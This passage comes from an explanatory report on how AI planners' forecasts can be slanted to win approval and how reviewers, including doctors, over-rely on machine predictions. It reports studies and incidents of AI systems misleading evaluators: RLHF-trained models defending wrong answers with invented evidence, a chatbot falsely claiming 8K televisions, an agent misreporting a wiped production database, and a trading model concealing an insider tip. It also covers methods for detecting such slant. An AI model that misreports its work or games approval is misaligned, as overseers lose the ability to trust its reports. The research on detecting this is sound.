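Chen and colleagues propose sometimes choosing between plans at random. Suppose the engineer tries the plan with the better forecast 90 percent of the time and the other plan 10 percent. The team divides each penalty by the chance of her trying that plan, so a result from the less favored plan counts about nine times as much as one from the favorite. On average, each forecast then counts the same whichever plan she favors, so the planner can't escape the penalty for a bad forecast by making its test unlikely. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only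 one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

Choosing at random means the engineer sometimes carries out a plan she believes is worse, which lowers the chance of a successful repair from 60 to 54.5 percent when forecasts are honest. She can try the less favored plan only 1 percent of the time, but each result from it then counts 100 times, so a few chance results can dominate the planner's score. Chen and colleagues prove that keeping forecasts honest requires, with rare exceptions, giving every available plan some chance of being tried. Nobody should delete the only backup for this purpose, so the team has to exclude such plans from the random choice or test them on a copy.

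Oesterheld and Conitzer instead pay the forecaster by the decision-maker's result. In effect, the forecaster buys shares in the project at a range of prices, and it stops buying when a share costs more than it expects the share to pay. Its purchases reveal the result it expects, and owning shares gives it a reason to recommend the best plan. For a plan that either succeeds (*y* = 1) or fails (*y* = 0), a simple version adds one point for success to the Brier penalty:

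*points = y − (p − y)²*

An honest planner's expected score is *q*² points, where *q* is the real chance of success. The expected score is 0.36 for A (*q* = 0.6) and 0.0025 for B (*q* = 0.05), so the planner gains by getting A tried and stating 60 percent.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that this approach can reward honesty only about the expected value of the result. Suppose one merge will certainly save 60 hours, and another has a 60 percent chance of saving 100 hours and a 40 percent chance of saving none. Both have an expected value of 60 hours, so the planner gains nothing by revealing which it is proposing. The team must also put a number on everything it cares about, including the lost marketing preferences that nobody thought to mention. If several forecasters take part, none should be able to profit from a bad result.

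Hudson's proposal avoids both random choice and the need to value every outcome. Two forecasters compete, and each one's points are its own score minus its rival's. For each plan, the engineer believes the more favorable forecast. If one forecaster gives A no chance and the other honestly gives it 60 percent, she tries A, and the dishonest forecaster expects to lose by 0.36 points. If both give A no chance, they tie, but either could expect to gain 0.36 points by telling the truth instead. A forecaster that exaggerates B's chance as 90 percent gets B tried, then expects to lose by 0.72 points to a rival that honestly said 5 percent.

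The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Two copies of one model that make the same mistake will tie, so competition between them won't expose the mistake. When forecasts are noisy, believing the more favorable one also worsens the optimizer's curse. Hudson shows that with two forecasters the engineer can use the average of their forecasts instead, under standard assumptions about her preferences.

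Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the models learned to influence the choice of action. Their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Competition also removed manipulative behavior that a model had already learned. These findings held when the competing models were slightly altered copies of one model, but the experiment was much simpler than a test on real plans would be.

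None of these scoring rules is enough if the planner also gains from approval, for example because its developer rewards completed tasks. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) addresses forecasters who have a stake in the decision. According to Chen and colleagues, the paper's solution is to compensate the forecaster when the decision goes against its interests, so that it has no reason to prefer one decision over another. A developer could apply the same principle by giving a planner equal credit whether the reviewer approves or rejects its plan. However, the 2011 model assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast, which is rarely true of plans.

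### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can affect the result of a plan as well as the choice between plans. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. In the example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent each produce a real chance of a run equal to the forecast. All three are accurate, but the bank would much prefer the 10 percent forecast.

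None of the three forecasts gets the best Brier score. By the paper's formula, the accurate forecasts of 10 and 90 percent each have an expected penalty of 0.09. If the newspaper announces that a bank run is certain, the real chance rises to 94.6 percent and the expected penalty falls to 0.054. A forecaster that aimed only for the best score would exaggerate the danger and probably cause the run.

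Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule that normally rewards honesty can fail in this way, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. For yes-or-no events, a specially designed rule can make the error as small as desired if the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that no rule can do this when there are more than two outcomes.

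In plan approval, a forecast usually influences the outcome by changing the precautions people take. If the forecast is reassuring, the engineer may run the merge with nobody on call, so that a small fault becomes a serious loss. If it is worrying, she may add checks that make the merge succeed, and the forecast then looks like a false alarm. The forecast should therefore state the precautions it assumes, for example "with a backup at midnight and two engineers on call".

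A forecast can also cause the failure it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a medical model can harm a group of patients while accurately separating those who will do well from those who will do badly. For instance, if doctors withhold a treatment from patients the model predicts will die, more of them die, which appears to confirm the prediction. The paper also shows that a model well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for decisions, because using it has changed nothing.

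The same could happen if the planner predicts trouble with the invoice table. The engineer allows only a short maintenance window, the merge runs out of time, and the log records the forecast as accurate. To detect this, the team would have to give some merges the same window regardless of the forecast.

### What training on approval does

The scoring examples describe what a planner could gain from a false forecast. Experiments with language models show that training can unintentionally teach a related behavior. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. A model can earn higher ratings by being right more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong.

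In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the difference. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged work the models had produced before and after the training, without knowing which version it came from. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

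The training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the work was correct. On questions the model answered wrongly both before and after one type of training, people accepted 41 percent of the earlier answers and 65 percent of the later ones. The corresponding rate for incorrect programs rose by 18 points. After training, the question-answering model more often defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

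In an approval procedure, a rise from 41 to 65 percent would mean that the reviewer approved almost 60 percent more of the harmful plans, although the plans were no worse. The 2024 experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems, and the judges worked under time pressure, so the results give little idea of how large the effect is in current planners. The incentive to be convincing may be stronger for forecasts, because the judges had the passage or program in front of them, while a reviewer can't inspect the future.

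Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied that situation in *RLHS*. A chatbot advised a customer choosing among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. Another language model played the customer and rated the chatbot either at the end of the conversation or after learning how the purchase turned out. The customer's result was −1 for a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

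Training the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation steadily raised satisfaction, but the customer's average result fell below zero, so the customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. Training it on ratings given after the outcome improved both satisfaction and results, and the chatbot admitted that no television met the requirement.

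Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if its simulated outcomes are inaccurate. A rating given at the end of a conversation depends on what the customer expects, which the chatbot can influence. The simulated outcome comes from a model without access to the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve it by raising expectations. The simulation still has to include the harms that matter. Most of the experiments used simulated customers and small models, although a study with human participants also found better results and higher satisfaction.

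If plans are rated by their results, a planner can learn to get good results in ways that nobody notices, as in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment. Rewarding plans according to the reviewer's advance judgment instead, as MONA does, still gives the planner a reason to persuade her. A developer could reward the plan according to the reviewer's judgment and the forecast for its accuracy, but would then need one of the repairs above to stop the planner from steering her towards predictable plans.

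### Evidence of deliberate misreporting

AI agents make false claims about their work, but showing that they do so deliberately is much harder. The browser agent that relied on a fake success message probably made an honest error. The coding agent that gave a false account of wiping a production database may have been hiding its mistake, or it may have produced a plausible story without keeping track of what it had done.

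Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for such cases outside the laboratory. They collected 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations that people posted on X and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, including lying to users, ignoring direct instructions and getting around safeguards. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing such behavior rose 1.7-fold, so growing public interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

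The collection shows that people encounter these behaviors in ordinary use, but not how often. Users are more likely to post a striking lie than an accurate progress report, and the number of people using agents may have grown. The 698 incidents also include open disobedience, which involves no false report. A screenshot of a false claim may not show whether the system had information that contradicted it.

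Controlled experiments can supply that information, but often in artificial settings. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment in which a model managed a share portfolio under pressure to perform and received an insider tip. When it reported to its manager, it sometimes gave a false explanation, and it wrote in its reasoning that it could not admit to using the tip. This looks like deliberate misreporting, because the reasoning and the report conflict. Summerfield and colleagues caution that researchers disagree about whether written reasoning reveals how a model reached its answer.

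Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI deception with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it. Summerfield and colleagues think the risk of AI deception is serious enough to deserve better evidence, so they want studies to use proper control conditions and to avoid describing models in terms of human motives without good reason.

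*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of deception. Several independent experiments found deceptive behavior, but it was unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or imitating patterns suggested by the artificial prompts. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for predicting behavior in real use. The review covers systems released up to mid-2025, so there may be stronger evidence for newer ones.

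When an AI planner falsely reports a clean rehearsal, an engineer can start checking every later report against the rehearsal's own records without first settling the debate over the cause. She should be slower to conclude that the planner is dishonest, because one striking case doesn't show whether its errors favor approval.

### Checking a planner's forecasts for slant

The team can check for slant by comparing each forecast with one the planner makes when nothing depends on it. After the engineer logs her decision but before the merge runs, the team gives a fresh copy of the planner the same plan and evidence, tells it that the decision has been made, and asks for the chance of success. The copy must not see the original forecast or learn whether she approved the plan.

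Suppose the forecasts for 100 plans average 96 percent when approval is at stake and 91 percent afterwards. If the differences between the paired forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average difference has a standard error of 1 point, so chance is unlikely to explain the 5-point gap. The team should also ask two fresh copies of the AI the same question when approval is at stake, to see how much the answers vary when the stakes are the same.

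A gap between the two settings suggests that the forecast depends on the stakes, as the agent's confidence did in *The Confidence Game*. Without a gap, the forecast may still be slanted, because training may have made the planner optimistic in every setting. However, optimism in both settings does not prove slant, since models overestimate their own work even without an obvious incentive.

The team can also rehearse a random sample of the plans the planner recommends and of those it advises against, then compare the forecast errors for the two groups. The log of results would never reveal the lie about plan A, because nobody tried that plan. If the plans the planner called hopeless succeed half the time in rehearsal, it may be understating the alternatives' chances of success.

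Selection can produce a similar pattern, because the planner tends to recommend plans it has overrated and reject plans it has underrated, even when it reports its best estimates. To separate the two explanations, the team can give two copies of the planner different goals and ask both for the same plan's chance of success. It asks one copy to get the plan approved and the other to find the best of several plans, including this one. Selection can't explain a consistent difference between their forecasts, because both are for the same plan.

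A cluster of forecasts just above an approval threshold can be further evidence of slanting. Suppose the company lets merges skip a rehearsal if their forecast is at least 95 percent, and the log contains 40 forecasts between 95 and 96 percent but only 3 between 94 and 95. The planner may be aiming for the threshold, or it may just favor round numbers. If the company raises the threshold to 97 percent and the forecasts then cluster just above 97, round numbers are no longer a good explanation.

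The engineer should also ask the planner what will happen if she does nothing. A planner that was merely optimistic would make this forecast too hopeful, but one that slants its forecasts to win approval would make it too gloomy. She can check these forecasts when she rejects a plan, because she then sees what happens without it. Suppose the planner forecast an average 30 percent chance of an outage within a month if she rejected its plans, and outages followed only 10 of 120 rejections, or about 8 percent. Part of that gap may be due to her rejecting the plans whose warnings she found least believable. To estimate how much, the team can ask a fresh copy of the planner for the chance of an outage in the same 120 cases, without mentioning that anyone has proposed a plan. If the copy's forecasts average 10 percent, her choice of which plans to reject can't explain most of the gap.

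## How doctors use machine predictions

A wrong forecast does harm only if the reviewer accepts it. The most controlled evidence on how often experts accept wrong forecasts comes from medicine, where researchers can take old cases with known answers, attach a wrong machine prediction to some of them, and count the doctors who follow it.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to each sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories that guide the patient's next steps. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

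Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81 and 25 percent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82 and 46 percent for the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job.

Beginners were 60 percentage points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones. Because the experiment included no readings without suggestions, it can't show how much of that gap came from wrong suggestions lowering accuracy and how much from right ones raising it. If beginners working alone would have chosen the correct category 60 percent of the time, for example, then right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

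Other features of the design may have enlarged the effect. Ten correct suggestions in a row gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system before it first failed. The category is not a diagnosis, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and a radiologist who was off by one category counted as wrong. But a system that errs on 30 percent of cases might make attentive radiologists suspicious, which would have reduced the effect. The most experienced group had only five members, so its figures are rough.

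A later study of false reassurance, by Adnan Taib's group at the University of Nottingham, tracked readers' eyes while they examined mammograms with AI help. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at those images less often and for less time. Part of the drop therefore came from readers taking in less of the evidence, before they weighed it against the AI's opinion.

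Correct AI marks can help radiologists search a mammogram. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women. With AI support, they spent more time on areas that contained real lesions and detected cancer more accurately.

### Wrong advice about diagnoses

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of sudden breathing failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Two of the cases came without AI and provided the baseline.

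Predictions from an ordinary model, shown with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over that baseline. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. That drop is much smaller than the gaps in the mammogram experiment. The baseline is probably one reason, because the 11.3 points include only the harm from bad advice and not the lost benefit of good advice.

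*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

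The physicians with clean advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, and those with flawed advice did so in 76.1 percent. These averages cover all six cases, though the advice was flawed in only three. If the errors did no damage in the other three, the share of wrong diagnoses in the flawed cases would have risen from about 10 percent to about 38. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of the participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. As with the mammograms, the comparison is with good advice, so some of the gap reflects help that the physicians with flawed advice didn't get.

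None of these designs shows whether a doctor who agrees with a wrong prediction copied it or would have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closest to distinguishing the two. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using 40 deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant followed every conversation and suggested diagnoses, which the doctor could see in 140 randomly chosen consultations but not in the other 120.

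When doctors could see the assistant's leading suggestion and it was wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, they still gave it first in 19 of 47 (40 percent). So roughly 70 percent of the agreement with visible errors would probably have happened anyway, because doctors often made the same mistake on their own. The rest, about 17 percentage points, looks like copying. The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from slightly below zero to 37 points, so the result is consistent with anything from no copying to a great deal of it.

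By the same counts, seeing the assistant's suggestions raised the doctors' agreement with correct ones from 64 to 82 percent and with wrong ones from 40 to 57 percent, about the same amount in each case. The doctors still gained overall because the assistant was right in 89 of the 140 consultations where they could see its suggestions. The share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the doctor's three candidates rose from 62 to 75 percent after statistical adjustment. This comparison somewhat overstates the assistant's benefit because the unaided doctors could not look anything up. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes the assistant.

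We can also estimate how often the doctors' first diagnosis was wrong when the assistant's was. Without visible suggestions, the doctors made 61 correct first diagnoses. The hidden suggestion was also correct in 47 of these, so the other 14 came from the 47 consultations where the assistant erred. The same subtraction gives 6 correct diagnoses in the 51 consultations where the doctors could see a wrong suggestion. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors were therefore wrong about 70 percent of the time without its suggestion and 88 percent of the time with it.

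| Study | Error counted | Without the wrong prediction | With it | What "without" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced | Wrong category | 20% | 80% | Right suggestion, other cases |
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced | Wrong category | 18% | 55% | Right suggestion, other cases |
| Taib's group | Missed cancer | 29% | 61% | No false reassurance |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Wrong diagnosis | Baseline | 11 points higher | No AI, other cases |
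| Qazi and colleagues | Wrong first diagnosis, all six cases | 10% | 24% | Right advice, other doctors |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Wrong first diagnosis | 70% | 88% | Hidden suggestion |

Only the last row compares how the same doctors did on cases the machine got wrong, with and without seeing its answers. It also has the highest miss rates, because the machine's mistakes arose naturally, on cases that were hard for everyone. Dratsch and colleagues chose which suggestions to falsify, so many of their wrong suggestions may have been for mammograms that a radiologist would normally find easy.

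### What experience protects against

Experienced doctors resist false alarms fairly well. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without, looking for bulges in the arteries. When the AI marked a bulge that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as clear in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. For moderately experienced readers, the number of clear ratings fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 in both conditions. Each group gave only 30 readings per condition, but every reader judged the same scans with and without the false alarm, which makes the comparison cleaner than in the mammogram experiment.

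In an editorial on the eye-tracking study, reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Paola Clauser noted that experienced radiologists used good judgment when the AI raised a false alarm but tended to go along with the AI when it missed a cancer. False alarms are probably easier to catch because they direct the radiologist to a particular spot, where she can see that nothing is wrong. To catch a missed cancer, she would have to search the whole image as carefully as if the AI had never read it.

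Experience also affects how much doctors gain from good predictions. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave each of 28 Chinese physicians five real cases of rare blood diseases. The physicians diagnosed each case alone, then again after seeing ten diagnoses suggested by a language model. Junior doctors and specialists from other fields improved significantly, and their scores no longer differed measurably from those of blood specialists. The blood specialists did not improve significantly.

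The Spanish study has a similar pattern. The doctors with the lowest unaided accuracy gained about 35 points from the assistant, and the best gained nothing measurable. Some of that contrast must be an artifact, because the researchers ranked the doctors by the same unaided consultations they used as the baseline. A doctor who was just unlucky in those consultations would seem to gain from the assistant even if it didn't help.

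A company choosing reviewers faces a trade-off, because junior engineers would probably gain the most from accurate forecasts but also lose the most from wrong ones. A reassuring forecast could still mislead a senior engineer, even one who has dismissed many false warnings.

### Whether explanations help

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians reject predictions made for bad reasons. They gave about half of the clinicians image-based explanations that showed what the model relied on. For the biased models, these explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations did not help the clinicians recover their accuracy.

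Written reasoning did no better in the study of rare blood diseases. After their second diagnosis, the physicians read the model's step-by-step reasoning and gave a third, which was not significantly better than the second. When the model's list lacked the right disease, the physicians' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and reading the reasoning did not change that. This result is weaker than it seems because the physicians could not have found the right disease in a list that lacked it. The reasoning could still have shown them that the list was unreliable, but there is no sign that it did.

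Two other experiments are more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The other groups saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and the ranked list by 2.5, but these two gains could be due to chance.

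In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model about 30 percent of the time when they saw its reasoning and 25 to 31 percent of the time when they saw only its answer. These figures fit poorly with the study's conclusion that reasoning helps physicians spot the model's mistakes. The extra accuracy with reasoning therefore probably came mostly from cases where the model was right. Some of it may also have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was correct on 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave a bare answer.

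The ranked list did worst on this measure. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63 to 80 percent of the time. This is surprising because a list of alternatives should encourage doubt. However, the formats were wrong on different numbers of cases, and radiologists might have made some of the list's errors even without seeing it.

In the second encouraging experiment, by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists followed a manipulated AI recommendation in 36 percent of cases when they saw it before making their own reading. Adding a heatmap, which colors the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, cut this to 18 percent, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When the radiologists made their own reading first, they still changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 34 percent of cases without a heatmap and 17 percent with one.

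Adding a heatmap to an AI's prediction doesn't always make doctors more accurate. In one experiment summarized in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

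The heatmap results may conflict because different kinds of doctors were reading the heatmaps. A radiologist who sees the AI pointing at healthy tissue can tell at a glance that it has made a mistake. The clinicians in the breathing-failure study were hospital generalists, who may not have known whether bone density matters for pneumonia. No experiment has compared the two groups directly, so this is a guess. If it is right, an explanation helps only when the reviewer can check it with knowledge she already has. "The merge is safe because the copy script handles all date formats" would help an engineer who has the script open and knows about the records from 2009, but would only reassure an engineer who doesn't.

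### When doctors ignore good predictions

Doctors also reject predictions they should accept. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 percent, only slightly more than the 74 percent scored by those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

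Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, also found that showing radiologists an AI's probabilities for chest X-rays did not improve their assessments on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. This study is closer to plan approval than most of the medical research because the AI gave probabilities and the radiologists answered with probabilities of their own.

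The researchers identified two mistakes that bias judgments in different directions. The radiologists gave the AI's probability too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the two as independent evidence, when both came largely from the same image. Suppose a patient has a 50 percent chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist and an AI each notice the same shadow and put the probability at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. If these were independent findings, the combined odds would be 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is a 94 percent probability. Because both estimates rest on the same shadow, the combined probability should stay near 80 percent. An engineer makes this second mistake when she reads a test log, thinks a merge is probably safe, and becomes nearly certain because the AI planner has read the same log and agrees.

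The researchers calculated that unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have them share it. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies with a similar result. Teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone, and no better than the stronger of the two.

In some large trials, AI has helped doctors find more cancers and precancerous growths. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. The share of cancers missed at screening fell from 26 to 20 percent, with no increase in false alarms. In a trial of 685 colonoscopies, doctors found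 a precancerous growth in 55 percent of patients when software marked suspicious tissue on the screen, compared with 40 percent without it.

These gains are compatible with the sharp drops in the experiments. If an AI misses few cancers, a screening program can find more cancers than before even if radiologists do badly on those few. Similarly, a forecast with few errors can help an engineer who misses nine in ten of them. The task also matters because some predictions are easier to check than others. A doctor can check a mark on a colonoscopy screen in a second by looking where it points, while checking a suggested diagnosis of a rare disease may require laboratory tests and take a week.

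### Reliance in ordinary practice

Most of these experiments used old or invented cases, so no patient was at risk. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for copying in two busy Chinese hospitals. A chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, who spent about 15 seconds reading each report.

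The researchers then tested whether a classifier could tell notes that specialists wrote after reading a chatbot report from notes written without one. It did hardly better than chance, and the two groups' notes on diagnosis, tests and treatment did not differ significantly. Tao and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote.

This finding is good evidence that the specialists didn't copy the reports wholesale, but much weaker evidence about what they did when a report was wrong. Suppose 5 percent of the reports contained a serious error and the specialists copied every one. The other 95 percent of the notes would look as they always had, so a test of the whole collection would probably find nothing. To measure the miss rate, researchers would have to identify the wrong reports and compare those patients' notes with notes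 on similar patients whose specialists had no report. The specialists also questioned each patient themselves, so they had fresh evidence, unlike a reviewer who reads only a plan and its forecast.

*Black Box Warning* cites a study of patients whose computer-read heart tracings wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and in 10 percent the patient received unnecessary drugs as a result.

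Long use of AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopists before and after they started using AI routinely. In procedures they did without AI, the share of patients in whom they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Because the study compared two periods, something else may have caused the drop. Even so, a company that measured its engineers' unaided miss rate before it introduced forecasts should measure it again a year later.

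### Predicting what will happen to a patient

Nearly all of this evidence concerns diagnosis, where the answer already exists when the doctor decides. An AI's forecast of how its plan will turn out is more like a prediction that a patient will deteriorate, develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or respond to a drug. Researchers have studied the accuracy of such predictions far more than how doctors react to wrong ones.

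Even a model in daily use can predict poorly. Sánchez reports that one widely discussed sepsis model had an AUROC of only 0.63 (0.5 is chance) when researchers tested it independently.

Such figures can mislead because doctors act on the warnings. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate. If nobody acts, the model will have flagged 40 of the 60 patients who deteriorate, and 40 percent of its warnings will have come true. Now suppose doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent 30 of the 40 expected deteriorations. Only 10 flagged patients and the same 20 others deteriorate, so the model seems to have flagged only a third of the cases, and 90 percent of its warnings look false.

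The better the treatment works, the more often a correct warning looks like a false alarm, because the predicted deterioration never happens. If nine warnings in ten look false, doctors may reasonably start ignoring them, and then the patients whom treatment was saving will deteriorate. The doctors would be underusing a good model, even though their skepticism would look healthy. The hospital can detect this by recording who received treatment because of a warning. It can also run the model silently on some wards, as the Spanish researchers did with their assistant, but only where withholding the warnings is ethical.

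One trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, did test advice about what to do. In it, 92 physicians worked through five cases based on real patients, choosing tests and treatments as information arrived in stages. NEJM Clinician reports that physicians with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with conventional resources alone. This is encouraging because choosing a treatment resembles choosing a plan. But the researchers scored the answers against experts' judgments, so the trial does not show how patients would have fared. The researchers also did not plant errors in the advice.

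### What carries over to plan approval

False reassurance is probably a danger in plan approval too, and it may be worse there than in medicine. A medical AI can err towards false alarm or false reassurance, whereas selection and slant both push a planner's forecasts towards optimism. The planner's errors will therefore often be the kind that experienced doctors handled worst.

A company can also use the Spanish study's method. It would log every forecast but hide some from the reviewer at random, then compare her decisions with and without the forecast on plans where the forecast was wrong. The difference would show how much of her agreement with wrong forecasts comes from copying them.

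The percentages from these experiments do not carry over to AI plans. The machine was typically wrong on 20 to 50 percent of cases, because the researchers had either planted errors or chosen cases that were difficult for models that are now outdated. If a planner is wrong on 2 percent of plans, a reviewer may go months without meeting an error, and these studies do not show how alert she would be when one came. A radiologist is also judging something that already exists, so she can examine the scan more closely and overrule the machine. An engineer can't inspect a plan's future results, but she can often rehearse the plan first, whereas a doctor can't try a treatment on a copy of the patient.

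## How forecasters use AI forecasts, and when a second opinion helps

Outside medicine, researchers have given people AI forecasts of future events. In one large experiment, even a deliberately bad assistant made people more accurate, which seems to contradict the medical results.

### A bad assistant that improved forecasts

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead. These included the closing value of a share index, the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea that December, and the number of commercial flights worldwide on New Year's Eve. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model, but told to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened). The control group had a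 much weaker chatbot that was told not to forecast.

Forecasters who used the good assistant had an average error 24 percent lower than the control group's, and those who used the overconfident one had an average error 28 percent lower. The difference between the two assisted groups was not significant, although the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were much worse, off by 13 to 471 percent compared with 4 to 55 percent for the good assistant's.

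Part of this is explained by a single question, which asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power. Many people seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead. The overconfident assistant led people to far larger numbers, which happened to be closer to the correct answer. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41 percent and the overconfident one by 29 percent. The researchers excluded the question only after seeing the data, so these figures are less reliable than the planned comparison.

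Either way, the bad assistant helped, whereas biased predictions made hospital clinicians less accurate. The control group may partly explain the difference, because it used a weak chatbot rather than none. If that chatbot distracted people, both assistants would look better than they were. Schoenegger and colleagues think AI help is unlikely to have done harm overall, but they acknowledge that their data can't rule it out.

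The questions were also unfamiliar. A radiologist often has a good idea of what a mammogram shows, so a wrong suggestion can pull her away from the right answer. Few people know how many flights operate worldwide in a day, and a forecast that is 46 percent too high may still be better than their own guess. On that question, the overconfident assistant's users had an average error of 0.03 control-group standard deviations, compared with 0.39 for the control group. On the migrant question, the assistant's forecast was almost six times the true number, and its users did about as well as the control group.

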